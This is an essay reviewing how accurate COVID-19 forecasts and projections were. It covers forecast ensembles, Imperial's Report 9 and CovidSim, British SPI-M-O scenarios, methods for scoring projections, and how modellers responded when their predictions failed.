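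Ensembles also performed well elsewhere, though they were not always best. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* compares an ensemble with 29 models over a year and finds that it did consistently well. In Germany and Poland the ensemble did well, but a few single models did slightly better. For influenza admissions to American hospitals, Sarabeth Mathis and colleagues at the CDC reported in 2024 that the ensemble came second in the 2021–22 season and fifth in 2022–23. Six of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second. For West Nile virus in the United States, the historical average beat the ensemble and most of its members, according to the review *Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health*.

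Giving more weight to models with good recent scores did not help in the American case forecasts or in the German-Polish study. Teams kept revising their models, and the rankings changed from week to week. Weights based on so few weeks of scores can reflect luck, which is another form of overfitting.

Combining models does not remove an error that they all share. If every team forecasts that current growth will continue, the ensemble forecast will too. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (2025) finds that an ensemble's errors tended to be larger when its members' forecasts were further apart, so disagreement between models can serve as a warning.

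### Does a theory of transmission help?

Bracher and colleagues cite three comparisons for seasonal diseases, two of influenza and one of dengue, in which descriptive models forecast slightly better than mechanistic ones, even though mechanistic models represent infection and immunity. These diseases recur, so descriptive models can be fitted to data from many earlier seasons. A new disease has no such data, which could favour mechanistic models.

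Funk and colleagues assessed Ebola forecasts for Sierra Leone from their partly mechanistic model. For up to three weeks ahead, the model's uncertainty was better calibrated than that of any of the simple models they tested. But its central forecast at three weeks was worse than a forecast of no change. These results cover only one partly mechanistic model and one outbreak.

COVID-19 produced no clear winner. The best American models of deaths included both mechanistic and mostly descriptive ones. Chharia and colleagues found that models combining mechanistic and machine-learning methods had the lowest average error in the first wave and the highest in the second. In the German-Polish study, models of the same type differed enormously. For German cases one week ahead, one compartmental model had the best WIS of all, 5,709, while another scored 29,004, more than twice the baseline's score.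 (The second figure includes penalties for two missed weeks.)

Such rankings cannot isolate the effect of theory, because the teams also differed in their data, skill and effort. A team that covers thirty countries, for example, usually cannot adjust its model to local conditions as a team that covers one can. In *Relating forecast performance to methodology*, Sherratt, Grah and colleagues therefore consider both a model's structure and whether its team tuned it to each country. The later version of their study, *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy*, also adjusts for differences in difficulty between the 181,851 European forecasts it analyses. Without such adjustments, a type of model could appear better just because the teams using it had chosen easier countries or quieter months.

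Simulated outbreaks avoid some of these problems because every model is tested on the same task. In the synthetic-outbreak study, mechanistic models improved relative to statistical ones when the forecast horizon lengthened from 7 to 14 days. This fits the usual advice to prefer mechanistic models for longer horizons. However, a simulated epidemic follows fixed transmission rules, which may favour models built on similar rules. The team also checked its results against data from the pandemic in Sweden.

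In *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues (2024) examined a model that had influenced policy in Austin, Texas, and found that it tended to forecast too many hospital and intensive-care patients, especially during surges. They blame the SIR framework. But they tested only this model, and they describe its method partly as curve-fitting, so the errors may not have come from its theory of transmission.

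Mechanistic and descriptive models may make similar forecasts over a few weeks. A mechanistic forecast has to assume something about future transmission, and many teams assumed it would stay at its latest level. Immunity usually changes little in a few weeks, so this assumption extends the current growth rate, as many descriptive models do. A good score over that period therefore mainly shows that the trend continued.

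Forecasts seem to have done better when they drew on knowledge of what was about to change. In the German-Polish study, one entry averaged the judgements of experts and other volunteers, who could take new restrictions into account before these affected the counts. It was often among the better forecasts and did well after changes in trend. Only seven of the 28 American models that forecast deaths explicitly assumed that people's behaviour would change during the forecast period.

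### Forecasts by artificial intelligence

Machine-learning models have competed in the hubs from early on, and one of them, LNQ-ens1, has the best real-time record for forecasting American cases. It combined three machine-learning models, using weights that its team chose by hand each week. It beat the hub's ensemble on most measures, and it was the only entry whose 95 per cent intervals contained at least 90 per cent of outcomes for counties, states and the whole country. But the team stopped forecasting in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves. Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether its success came from the models, the data or the weekly human judgement.

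Papers on later models report larger gains. *Incorporating variant frequencies data into short-term forecasting for COVID-19 cases and deaths* describes a deep-learning model whose inputs include data on new variants, people's movements and the climate. Over a year, it beat the CDC ensemble on every measure, especially for forecasts three and four weeks ahead. The variant data plausibly helped, because a fast-spreading variant can change the trend before the change shows up in total cases.

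Comparisons with the CDC ensemble are fair only if both sides forecast live. A modeller who returns to a past period knows which data proved useful and which counts officials corrected, which the ensemble's contributors could not know when they made their forecasts. Bracher and colleagues warn that some benefit of hindsight remains even when a retrospective test imitates live conditions. *A prospective evaluation of AI-augmented epidemiology to forecast COVID-19* calls live testing essential and applies it to a model for the United States and Japan.

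In 2025 Eser Aygün and colleagues at Google described a system in which a language model writes forecasting programs, tests them and keeps improving the best ones. In a retrospective comparison, fourteen of its programs beat the CDC ensemble at forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions. A search through many programs can find some that fit one season by luck, so a much harder test would be to submit the winners, unchanged, to a forecasting hub before the next season begins.

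## Projections, worst cases and predictions that change behaviour

The forecast hubs scored short-term forecasts, but many of the best-known numbers of the COVID-19 pandemic were projections. When one was far from the actual figure, its defenders usually replied that it was a projection and not a forecast, that it was a worst case, or that people had acted on it and so prevented the predicted outcome. Any of these replies can be correct, but people can use any of them to excuse almost any error.

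A projection has the form "if A, then B", and it is wrong only if A happens and B doesn't. Suppose modellers project 2,000 hospital admissions a day if schools reopen, and admissions peak at 300. If the schools stayed closed, the projection may still be right. If they reopened, it looks wrong, but A usually includes other assumptions, such as that people go on meeting as often as before and that no new variant appears. The more assumptions there are, the easier it is to find one that failed. The reply "it was only a projection" is sound if the modellers stated the assumption in advance, someone can show that it failed, and the failure was large enough to explain the error.

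### Report 9 and its assumptions

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), whose projections helped to persuade the British government to lock down. The team used CovidSim, an individual-based model that they had adapted from their earlier work on pandemic influenza. The model places simulated people in households, schools and workplaces, using data on population density, class sizes and commuting. In the model, about a third of transmission happens at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third in the wider community.

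The team assumed an R0 of 2.4, based on early growth in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. They assumed that one infection led to the next after 6.5 days on average and that 0.9 per cent of infections were fatal. They then adjusted the number of early infections until the model reproduced the deaths recorded by 14 March.

The effects of policies were also assumptions. General social distancing, for example, was assumed to cut contacts by 25 per cent at work and 75 per cent in the community.

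| Scenario for Great Britain, with R0 at 2.4 | Projected deaths |
|---|---|
| No control measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 |
| Mitigation for about three months: isolation of cases, household quarantine, distancing by people over 70 | about 250,000 |
| Suppression: isolation of cases, household quarantine, distancing by everyone | 85,000–100,000 over two years |
| Suppression as above, with schools and universities closed | 8,700–51,000 over two years |

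The ranges for suppression depend on how many new intensive-care cases a week would trigger distancing and closures, and on how far cases had to fall before the government lifted these measures. Under the best mitigation policy, patients would still need eight times as many intensive-care beds as hospitals could provide. The team therefore recommended suppression, and expected distancing to be needed at least two-thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived.

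Ferguson and colleagues projected 510,000 deaths in a scenario with no control measures and no change in people's behaviour. They described this scenario as unlikely, and thought that people would probably change their behaviour even without orders. Britain locked down a week later, so the lower death toll does not refute the projection. The projection also does not estimate what would have happened without a lockdown, because it assumes that people would not have changed their behaviour on their own. Subtracting the actual deaths from 510,000 therefore does not give the number of lives saved by lockdown.

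The figure also depends little on the detail of CovidSim. By the final-size equation of the SIR model, 88 per cent of people would catch a virus with an R0 of 2.4. If 0.9 per cent of those infected died, a population of 65 million would have about 515,000 deaths.

### Predictions that prevent themselves

A prediction is self-defeating if people respond to it in a way that stops it from coming true. Report 9 may be an example, since Northcott (2022), in *Pandemic Modeling, Good and Bad*, considers it a large factor in the decision to lock down. The World Economic Forum's *Lessons from COVID-19 modeling* argues more broadly that models saved lives by changing behaviour and "should be viewed as successes". It adds that testing their accuracy by taking no action would cause too many deaths.

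If a model counts as a success whenever its prediction prompts action and fewer people then die than it predicted, its accuracy hardly matters. Suppose three models predict 100,000, 500,000 and 5 million deaths without action, a government locks down in response, and 40,000 people die. All three models would count as successes, although at most one was close to the number who would have died without action. A prediction that leads people to take sensible precautions is useful, but it may still be badly wrong.

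Researchers can test whether behaviour explains an error without letting an epidemic run unchecked. Suppose hospitals admit 100 patients a day, Rt is 1.5 and each infection leads to the next after five days. If nothing changes, admissions will reach 100 × 1.5⁶, or 1,139 a day, after 30 days. Instead they reach 150. If changed behaviour explains the whole difference, Rt must have averaged about 1.07, which means people cut their contacts by about 29 per cent.

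If a survey finds that people cut their contacts by only 20 per cent, Rt should have been 1.2 and admissions should have reached 299. The change in behaviour then explains most of the error, but the model is still wrong by a factor of two. Without a survey or another independent measurement, modellers can assume whatever change in behaviour makes the numbers match, just as they could with a transmission rate that is free to vary.

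A measured change in behaviour does not show that the prediction caused it. A test of the model's accuracy does not depend on what caused the change, but a claim that the model saved lives does.

### How accurate CovidSim was

Since Britain chose suppression, the suppression scenarios are a better test of CovidSim than its projection of 510,000 deaths. With all four measures and R0 at 2.4, the model projected between 8,700 and 51,000 deaths in Great Britain over two years. Knock and colleagues estimated 48,600 deaths in England in the first wave alone, close to the top of that range. The modelled measures let most people go to work, and the real lockdown was stricter. Weaker restrictions therefore cannot explain why so many people died so soon, but a late start might.

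Northcott reports clearer misses. In late March 2020, after lockdown had begun, Ferguson told Parliament that British deaths would level off at about 20,000. On 20 March, official advisers who had drawn on Report 9 wrote that London would very likely run out of intensive-care capacity by the end of the month, even if the government took additional measures that day. The government did take additional measures, and London kept enough capacity. The projection defence does not apply here, because the advisers' prediction covered the case in which the government acted.

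Philosophers have disagreed about how much such comparisons count against the model. Eric Winsberg, Jason Brennan and Chris Surprenant argued that CovidSim had greatly overestimated deaths and intensive-care use in Sweden and Florida. Philippe van Basshuysen and Lucie White disputed their reading of the evidence. The main question is how closely real conditions must match a scenario before an inaccurate projection counts as a failure of the model. Ferguson and colleagues presented results only for Great Britain and the United States, but called them "equally applicable to most high-income countries". It is therefore reasonable to test the model against Sweden, but the comparison has to allow for how much Swedes voluntarily reduced their contacts.

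Northcott sides with the critics. He acknowledges that the actual mix of policies never exactly matched a CovidSim scenario, but finds that even the projections for similar policies were not approximately right. They were also wrong about how quickly deaths would accumulate and how soon restrictions would have to return. He adds that it would be worse if the model could not be tested at all, because nobody could then find and correct its errors. He concludes that CovidSim has no epistemic value, meaning it gives no good reason to believe its results.

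In *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) reran the CovidSim code with data available in March 2020 and found that it would have forecast the epidemic well with an R0 of about 3.5.

A higher R0 makes a large difference because deaths lag about three weeks behind infections. If each generation takes exactly 6.5 days, infections grow 17-fold in three weeks with an R0 of 2.4 and 57-fold with an R0 of 3.5. Two versions of the model can therefore match the same deaths in mid-March while one has more than three times as many current infections as the other. It is already too late to prevent many of the deaths these infections will cause.

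Imperial reported this result under the headline *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections*. In *Covid-19*, a commentary for the same journal, Ackland (2020), who had helped rerun the model, wrote that it "has proved remarkably accurate". But an R0 of 3.5 is well outside the range that Report 9 had considered, and Ackland's team finished their study in June, when they could see which value matched the deaths. Their result shows that CovidSim could fit the first wave after a change to one important parameter, but not that the March projections were accurate.

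Ackland also points out that infections fell during lockdown and rose again afterwards, as the model had predicted. Almost any transmission model would have predicted this, so it is weak evidence for CovidSim. Imperial has also released files that reproduce the tables in Report 9, with a certificate from an independent check. These files let others repeat the calculations but do not test the results against the epidemic.

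The rerun drew attention to the model's finding that closing schools reduced the immediate demand for intensive care but could increase total deaths. This also appears in Report 9's figures for mitigation. The best policy cut peak demand for beds by 67 per cent and deaths by about 49 per cent. Adding school closures cut peak demand by as much as 81 per cent, but deaths by only about 30 per cent. Closures mainly protect young people, who seldom die of COVID-19, and leave more of them susceptible when restrictions end, so a later wave can spread through them to older people.

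Rice and colleagues also found that none of the proposed mitigation strategies would keep deaths below 200,000 without an effective vaccination programme. Vaccination began in Britain that December, so the later death toll doesn't test their finding. The projection defence is sound here because the researchers stated in advance that their figure assumed no effective vaccination programme, and that assumption did not hold.

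### Reopening England in July 2021

England lifted most of its remaining restrictions on 19 July 2021. Twelve days earlier, the government's modelling committee, SPI-M-O (2021), published scenarios in which the reproduction number on that date was 1.1, 1.5, 1.8 or 2.1. The scenarios ranged from 100 to 10,000 hospital admissions a day, according to Streicher and colleagues. Admissions actually peaked at about 1,000 a day.

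Streicher and colleagues argue that a range this wide is useless for planning. Preparing for the upper limit, which they say the advisers recommended, would have meant preparing 9,000 too many beds. But SPI-M-O advised the government only to have contingency plans ready and to use them when admissions reached half the level that hospitals could not sustain, because infections that had already happened could double admissions. Such a plan requires close monitoring rather than thousands of empty beds, and can work even if nobody knows which scenario will occur.

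The committee also explained that the range was so wide because nobody could predict how people would behave after 19 July. The London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM, 2021) gave the same warning about its own projections. Using their central assumptions about vaccines, modellers at the University of Warwick projected that admissions would peak at about 500 to 950 a day if people took some seven months to return to normal behaviour, and at 1,300 to 4,800 if they took one month.

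The lower Warwick range, which assumed that people would return to normal slowly, was close to the actual peak. This supports the model only if people did return to normal slowly, so evaluating it means comparing both its assumptions and its results with what happened.

SPI-M-O also said that the prevalence of infection would "almost certainly remain extremely high" for the rest of the summer. Reported cases had peaked at 44,876 a day by 16 July, before restrictions ended, then stayed around 30,000 a day from August to November. Streicher and colleagues count this as a failed prediction, but it is hard to score because the committee never defined "extremely high", and 30,000 cases a day might qualify. A clearer problem is that the models assumed people would not react to rising infections. If nobody could predict behaviour, the committee had little basis for being almost certain about prevalence.

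In a BBC interview on 18 July, Ferguson said it was "almost inevitable" that cases would reach 100,000 a day, but they did not come close that summer.

SPI-M-O later suggested that a change in behaviour might have caused the sudden fall in cases, and mentioned the "pingdemic", in which large numbers of people received contact-tracing app alerts telling them to isolate. The explanation is plausible, because the reproduction number had been about 1.2 to 1.4, and a cut in transmission of 17 to 29 per cent would have brought it down to one. But it does not explain why the projections were at first too low, with admissions above their upper limit until about the end of July. Most of those patients had caught the virus before the reopening could have had much effect, so the modellers had been too confident about the near future.

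### Omicron and the worst case

In December 2021 the Omicron variant was spreading in England, with infections doubling about every two days. On 15 December, SPI-M-O (2021) summarised projections from two university groups.

| Restrictions in England | Peak admissions per day | Peak deaths per day |
|---|---|---|
| "Plan B", the rules already in force | 3,000–10,000 | 600–6,000 |
| Rules similar to those of late April 2021, with indoor hospitality closed | 3,000–7,000 | 500–3,000 |
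| Rules similar to those of March 2021, with non-essential shops also closed | 1,500–5,000 | 200–2,000 |

The committee wrote above its table, "These are not forecasts or predictions." The government kept Plan B, and deaths peaked at 202 a day, a third of the table's lowest figure for that policy and almost exactly the lowest figure for the strictest alternative.

Streicher and colleagues argue that a projection becomes a forecast once its scenario occurs. Their argument holds for the scenario's policy, but the scenario also assumed that people would behave as they had under similar rules in the past. The modellers could therefore say that people had been unusually cautious over Christmas.

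Public caution explains only part of the error. Streicher and colleagues report about 10 deaths for every 100 hospital admissions in this wave, which implies a peak of roughly 2,000 admissions a day. The projections were therefore too high by a factor of at least 1.5 for admissions and at least three for deaths. If people avoid infection, admissions and deaths should fall by similar proportions. The larger error for deaths suggests that the models also overestimated how many patients would die. A later SPI-M-O statement attributed the much lower fatality rate in care homes to a milder variant and effective vaccines.

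A common defence was that the modellers had presented worst cases. This could explain the upper limit of 6,000 deaths a day, but not why the lower limit of 600 was three times the actual peak. Streicher and colleagues also doubt that the upper limit was a reasonable worst case. No scenario in the table had more than 10,000 admissions a day, so 6,000 deaths would mean about 60 deaths per 100 admissions, unless many people died outside hospital. The ratio was 43 deaths per 100 admissions in England's first wave, 32 in the Alpha wave and 16 in the Delta wave.

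A worst case is useful to a hospital deciding how much spare capacity to keep. It can also be tested if modellers state the probability of a worse outcome. Suppose they publish worst cases for 100 separate local outbreaks, each with a one-in-20 chance of a worse outcome. About five outbreaks should turn out worse. If none does, the worst cases are probably too pessimistic, and if 20 do, they are too optimistic. A worst case without a probability is much harder to test, because only a worse outcome can count against it, and a modeller can avoid that by choosing a high enough number.

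The modellers had good reasons to consider severe outcomes. SPI-M-O expected it to take four to six weeks to find out how dangerous Omicron was, and warned that restrictions introduced after admissions had clearly risen would come too late. One expert quoted in the Science Media Centre's *Expert reaction to new SPI-M-O consensus statement on COVID-19* (2021) said that reports of milder disease in South Africa were "not directly transferable" to Britain, mainly because South Africans are much younger on average. But this uncertainty was also a reason to include a mild outcome, and a lower limit of 600 deaths left out the possibility that the South African reports were a good guide to Britain.

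Some of the advisers' statements did not depend on a scenario. SPI-M-O thought it highly likely (a probability of 80 to 90 per cent on its scale) that there would be 1,000 to 2,000 admissions a day by the end of the year, which appears to have been about right. The *SAGE 98 minutes*, from a meeting of the government's main scientific advisory group, record high confidence that transmissibility and immune escape would affect admissions much more than severity would. Admissions did rise despite the milder disease, but this statement did not cover deaths, for which the change in severity was very important.

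### When critics treat projections as forecasts

Critics can also misapply the distinction between projections and forecasts. John Ioannidis, a prominent critic of pandemic modelling, worked with Cripps and Tanner on *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), which listed earlier failures to support their argument that epidemic forecasting has a poor record. Hellewell checked two of these examples in *Is COVID-19 forecasting bad, or are you just projecting?* and found that neither was a forecast.

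The first was a prediction of up to 150,000 British deaths from BSE, or mad cow disease. It came from a 2002 paper, co-written by Ferguson, on what might happen if BSE had spread from cattle to sheep. Ferguson and his colleagues said they were not estimating whether it had. They considered three scenarios: no spread between sheep, spread only within flocks, and spread both within and between flocks. The figure of 150,000 was the upper limit for the third. Ioannidis and colleagues compared it with actual deaths, although the sheep epidemic it assumed had not occurred.

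The second example was a projected range of 3,100 to 65,000 British deaths from swine flu in 2009, when 457 people died. Hellewell traced it to Liam Donaldson, then England's chief medical officer, who had apparently multiplied several possible infection rates by several possible fatality rates. For example, if 30 per cent of 61 million people caught the virus and 0.35 per cent of those died, there would be about 64,000 deaths. The calculation assumed no response to the epidemic, but nearly 40 per cent of the people at highest risk received a vaccine. Hellewell accepts that the assumed fatality rates were also too high, so the critics had found a real error, but they overstated it by ignoring the assumption of no response.

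Hellewell, a co-author of the paper by Streicher and colleagues, admits that his own group's weekly COVID-19 forecasts for the British government were often worse than assuming no change. He does not think the distinction between forecasts and projections excuses modellers, and he calls those who only ever publish projections "quite evasive" because they avoid any test of their ability to predict.

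### How to score a projection

Hellewell proposes running the model again with the conditions that occurred. If modellers projected admissions for vaccine coverage of 60 and 80 per cent, and actual coverage was 71 per cent, they would put 71 into the original model and compare the result with actual admissions. If the new inputs are accurate, any remaining error comes from the model, but Hellewell warns that conditions such as behaviour are hard to measure.

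The test also requires modellers to leave everything else unchanged. They can look up the date of a lockdown, but choosing a value of R0 because it matches the deaths recalibrates the model. The CovidSim rerun depended on this kind of recalibration, so it was not a full test of the original projections.

Another method is to score only the scenarios that came close to reality. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) applied it to 14 rounds of projections that the hub published between February 2021 and November 2022. Each round had four scenarios, usually made by combining two values of one uncertain factor, such as vaccine uptake, with two values of another, such as how easily a variant spreads. Four to nine teams modelled each scenario, and the hub combined their projections into an ensemble.

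Howerton and colleagues first checked the scenarios' assumptions. For 14 of the 19 factors they could check, the real value fell between the scenarios' low and high values. But in half of the rounds, a new variant that the scenarios had not allowed for became dominant, after 22 weeks on average. The researchers left out the weeks after that point. For the remaining weeks, they kept the scenarios whose assumptions were closest to actual vaccination rates and variant characteristics, which left about 31 per cent of the projections. They did not choose scenarios by how well the projections had matched the outcome, a method that would have guaranteed a flattering result.

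| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the ensemble's 95% intervals | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Median coverage of single models' 95% intervals | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Ensemble's relative WIS against "no change" | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Ensemble's relative WIS against four-week forecasts | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

The ensemble was much better than a forecast of no change, though still overconfident. It did worse than the American forecast hub's four-week forecasts, but forecasters there could use more recent data for most of the period. It was also poor at anticipating changes. It correctly predicted whether numbers would rise, fall or stay level 43 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. Hospitals most need warning of increases, but the ensemble correctly predicted only 24 per cent of them.

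The method can distinguish errors in the assumptions from errors in the models. In the summer of 2021, the hub's scenarios covered the true transmissibility of the Delta variant, but the projections still missed the size and timing of the wave, so the transmissibility assumption did not cause the error. Howerton and colleagues suspect that, among other causes, vaccine protection faded faster than expected and people changed their behaviour.

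A good score can also be misleading. If the models worked properly, the projections with the most realistic assumptions should have been the most accurate, but this was true in only 24 of 42 comparisons. The ensemble was therefore sometimes right for the wrong reasons. The researchers also had no data to check assumptions about restrictions. They suggest that rerunning the models with observed conditions might be a better test.

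The hub did particularly well during the first Omicron wave, for which the British projections were far too high. Its scenarios covered the variant's actual severity and ability to spread, and Howerton and colleagues think early data from South Africa helped.

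## Whether failed predictions are acknowledged

Modellers seem to rarely publish detailed accounts of where their long-range projections went wrong, though the American Scenario Modeling Hub did. They test short-term forecasts more often, but seldom thoroughly enough to expose a bad model. When they admit a particular failure, it is often because journalists or politicians have asked about it.

### How often papers include a test

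*An evaluation of prospective COVID-19 modelling studies in the USA* (Nixon, Jindal and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 136 papers from March 2020 to August 2021. Of these, 119 came from journals in the top tenth of their fields by citations, and 17 were preprints from teams in the American forecast hub. The review left out papers that only fitted a model to past data.

In 63 of the papers, modellers made predictions up to four weeks ahead. The table shows how they tested them.

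| Short-term papers | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 63 |
| Compared predictions with data from after the fitting period | 47 |
| Of those 47, also compared the model with a baseline | 7 |
| Of those 47, also checked the prediction intervals | 6 |
| Showed predictions from one date only | 39 |
| Showed predictions made over more than two months | 14 |

Three-quarters of the short-term papers included a test on later data, but most of the tests were weak. Without a baseline, a reader can't tell whether a small error comes from a good model or from a month when little changed. On 8 September 2021, only a quarter of the models in the forecast hub were beating the "no change" baseline for cases, though three-quarters were beating it for deaths. Few modellers checked their prediction intervals against later data, although overconfidence is one of the most common faults in epidemic forecasts. Half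 of all 136 papers gave no numerical uncertainty for their predictions.

A test from a single date is easy to pass if the modeller can choose the date. Suppose a model forecasts well from half of all starting dates. A modeller who tries five unrelated dates has a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one good result to show. Modellers also run these tests before they publish, by comparing the model's predictions with recent data they held back, and can still change the model if the result is poor. The counts therefore don't measure how modellers respond when a published prediction fails.

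Papers from hub teams did better. Of the 14 that made short-term predictions, 12 tested them on later data, and only one showed predictions from a single date. These teams had a long series of weekly forecasts to report. Several members of Nixon's team had helped to run the hub or sent it forecasts, which gave them a reason to favour it, but counting dates requires little judgement.

The review has no such figures for the 82 papers that made predictions more than four weeks ahead, because Nixon and colleagues decided beforehand to examine testing only in the short-term papers. They argued that long-range models rest on assumptions about the future that do not match reality, so comparing their results with the outcome would be unfair.

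This decision left out the kind of prediction that governments used when considering lockdowns and reopening, as well as some ordinary forecasts. The team had wanted to separate forecasts from projections, but modellers used the terms so inconsistently that the team sorted papers by how far ahead they looked instead. A five-week forecast with no stated conditions therefore counted as a projection, and 28 of the 82 papers presented only one scenario. Researchers can score at least some long-range predictions, as the Scenario Modeling Hub later did by choosing the scenarios closest to reality. Modellers have even less reason to test such predictions if reviewers treat them as untestable.

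In a later review, *Computational forecasting using Swedish data in the vaccination phase*, Saxne Jöud, Thorén and colleagues (2026) searched for COVID-19 predictions for Sweden in 2021 and 2022. Of 2,034 publications, six met their criteria. Five of the six included some measure of accuracy, compared with one of five forecasting papers from 2020. But the tests were not demanding, because they all used the same population and period as the model, and no team had published a forecast before the outcome was known and then checked it. Three of the papers described their models too briefly for anyone to reproduce them. Six papers from one country are too few to establish a trend.

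Outsiders often can't check a group's past forecasts. Friedman and colleagues screened 386 COVID-19 models for their international comparison and could include only seven. Some models covered too few countries or did not forecast deaths, but the vast majority of groups had not released enough information, including dated copies of their past forecasts. If a group replaces a forecast and keeps no public copy of the old one, nobody else can compare the old forecast with what happened.

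### Why modellers seldom look back

Hellewell, who worked on forecasts for the British government at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, blames career incentives. Young researchers work on contracts of one to three years and need publications to get the next one. If a modeller checked an old projection and found it accurate, journals would consider the paper dull. If the projection were inaccurate, the paper would damage a model on which colleagues had built careers and a funder had spent millions. Checking another group's work is even less rewarding. Failures are also easy to excuse because a mechanistic model is always a work in progress.

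According to Hellewell, modellers before the pandemic usually demonstrated that a model had improved by adding detail and fitting past data more closely, a standard that can reward overfitting. Few people demanded a harder test, because the models were mostly used to support giving people useful things such as mosquito nets. Accuracy mattered much more once models were used to support lockdowns, but by then the modellers advising the government were busy producing new projections for each wave and reopening.

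Some evidence from papers fits this account. In the American review, the most common subject area for the journals was applied mathematics, and public health was not among the top five. Saxne Jöud and colleagues found that the Swedish papers mainly set out to design or refine a model, and that none had health policy as its primary aim. A modeller with that goal needs enough data to demonstrate a method, but has little reason to check a year later how the model performed.

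Hellewell wrote in November 2021 that nobody had evaluated the earlier projections from SPI-M-O, the government's modelling committee. Three years later, Streicher and colleagues wrote that SAGE, the scientific advisory group to which the committee reported, had never compared its models' past performance with that of simple descriptive models. Hellewell co-wrote the later paper, so it isn't independent confirmation.

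Several groups of modellers have evaluated their own predictions, which would hardly ever happen if the incentives were as strong as he suggests. Funk and colleagues scored their own Ebola forecasts in 2019, and Imperial College London's team later did the same for its COVID-19 forecasts. Friedman and colleagues, most of them from IHME, scored the institute's model alongside six others and released their data and code. The organisers of the American hubs published unflattering results for both case forecasts and scenarios.

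These examples support a narrower version of the argument. All but the scenario evaluation concern forecasts, not projections of what a policy would do. Evaluating forecasts is the purpose of a hub and leads to publications for its organisers. Teams that score their own models can also present the results generously, as Imperial's team did when it called its errors small. Friedman and colleagues wrote of "surprisingly good performance" and took their main accuracy figures from models released in October 2020 or later. They put results for earlier months and discontinued models in a supplement, so the main figures don't show how IHME's original fitted curve scored.

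Journals were evidently willing to publish reports of fairly successful predictions, though Hellewell had doubted they would be. But published papers can't show how many modellers checked their predictions, disliked the results and did not report them.

In Britain, no official body had the job of scoring the models either. Ed Humpherson, head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, told a committee of MPs in March 2022 that his office had pressed for modellers to disclose their assumptions. According to the UK Parliament transcript, the office had not directly considered whether another model would have been better.

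### From withdrawal to reinterpretation

Well-known failures show how particular groups responded when a prediction went wrong. They can't show what share of modellers admit their mistakes, or whether modellers are more evasive than other experts, because they involve famous groups, large errors and people whom journalists or politicians questioned. A group that quietly dropped a bad forecast may have left no record.

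The South African COVID-19 Modelling Consortium responded most openly to its failed predictions. Streicher and colleagues report that its first short-term forecasts were inaccurate. In the second wave it "made the difficult decision not to produce model-based projections" and instead developed measures for detecting and tracking the wave. By the third wave it had enough experience to resume projections, and it published short-term forecasts from descriptive models and longer ones from mechanistic models. Streicher and colleagues credit this change for the consortium's success with Omicron. However, they give no scores for its Omicron projections, so it is hard to tell how much the new methods helped.

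The CDC also withdrew forecasts of COVID-19 cases when it stopped posting them in December 2021. The forecast hub's organisers later published results showing that these forecasts had performed poorly.

People who use forecasts can respond to errors too. Quanta Magazine's *The Hard Lessons of Modeling the Coronavirus Pandemic* reports that Pennsylvania State University planned to bring students back in mid-January 2021. Matthew Ferrari and other modellers advising the university noticed that many models in the CDC's ensemble had forecast too few cases for three to four weeks in a row. They concluded that the next few weeks would probably also be worse than forecast. Partly for this reason, the university postponed the students' return to 15 February.

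A more common response is to replace the model without saying that the old one failed. IHME used its fitted curve until 29 April 2020, a hybrid model from 4 to 26 May and a third model from 29 May. The hybrid's first four-week forecast could not be checked until 1 June, after the institute had replaced the model. Such frequent changes make it difficult to hold a group to its record, because few of the current model's forecasts are old enough to check.

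The revisions were partly disclosed. Friedman and colleagues date and describe each version, and Quanta Magazine reports that the institute became more open about its assumptions and methods. Friedman and colleagues attribute the changes to new data and a better understanding of the disease. Both reasons may be true, but the paper does not mention the first model's errors. Replacing a bad model is better than keeping it, but users need to know how badly the old one performed to decide how far to trust the new one.

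Susanna Manrubia, a systems biologist in Madrid, told Quanta Magazine that the Spanish government had similarly revised its predictions, announcing first that the epidemic would peak by Friday, then that it might peak in the middle of the following week. She said these dates were "all systematically wrong" because nobody was paying attention to the uncertainty.

British modellers openly conceded some errors, usually when questioned. In June 2021 their projections helped to persuade Boris Johnson, then prime minister, to delay the end of restrictions by four weeks. By 1 July, hospital admissions were much lower than expected. UnHerd's *Govt modeller* (2021) features an interview about what the forecasts had got wrong.

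Neil Ferguson's response to his own forecast was harder to classify. On 18 July 2021 he called 100,000 cases a day almost inevitable. Cases then fell, which surprised scientists who had predicted a sharp rise (Medical Xpress, 2021). On 27 July he said the end of the British pandemic could be just months away, because vaccines had greatly reduced the risk of severe illness and death (Reuters, *End of Britain's COVID pandemic might be near, epidemiologist Ferguson says*, 2021).

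Ferguson had clearly changed his outlook within nine days. He later told Politico, in a remark quoted in UnHerd's *Have I been unfair to Neil Ferguson?*, "I'm quite happy to be wrong if it's wrong in the right direction." A forecast that is too high can still do harm by leading to unnecessary restrictions, even though a milder epidemic than predicted is welcome.

Graham Medley, who chaired the modelling committee, made the fullest concessions. More than a month after the Omicron projections, he told PoliticsHome's *Why is Covid modelling so controversial?* that hospital admissions had been much lower than projected. He said there were several possible reasons, but the modellers did not have full data on them. MPs questioned him at length in March 2022.

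According to the UK Parliament transcript, Medley explained that Omicron took less time to pass from one person to the next than earlier variants, so each case infected fewer people than it had seemed from the variant's rapid growth. He said people had also changed their behaviour sharply in mid-December, and the modellers had not known what effect booster vaccinations would have. An MP pointed out that Danish modellers had allowed for voluntary changes in behaviour. "We have not included that. Maybe that is an error," Medley replied. He also recalled that in September 2021 the committee had said which outcome it expected, and "we got it wrong".

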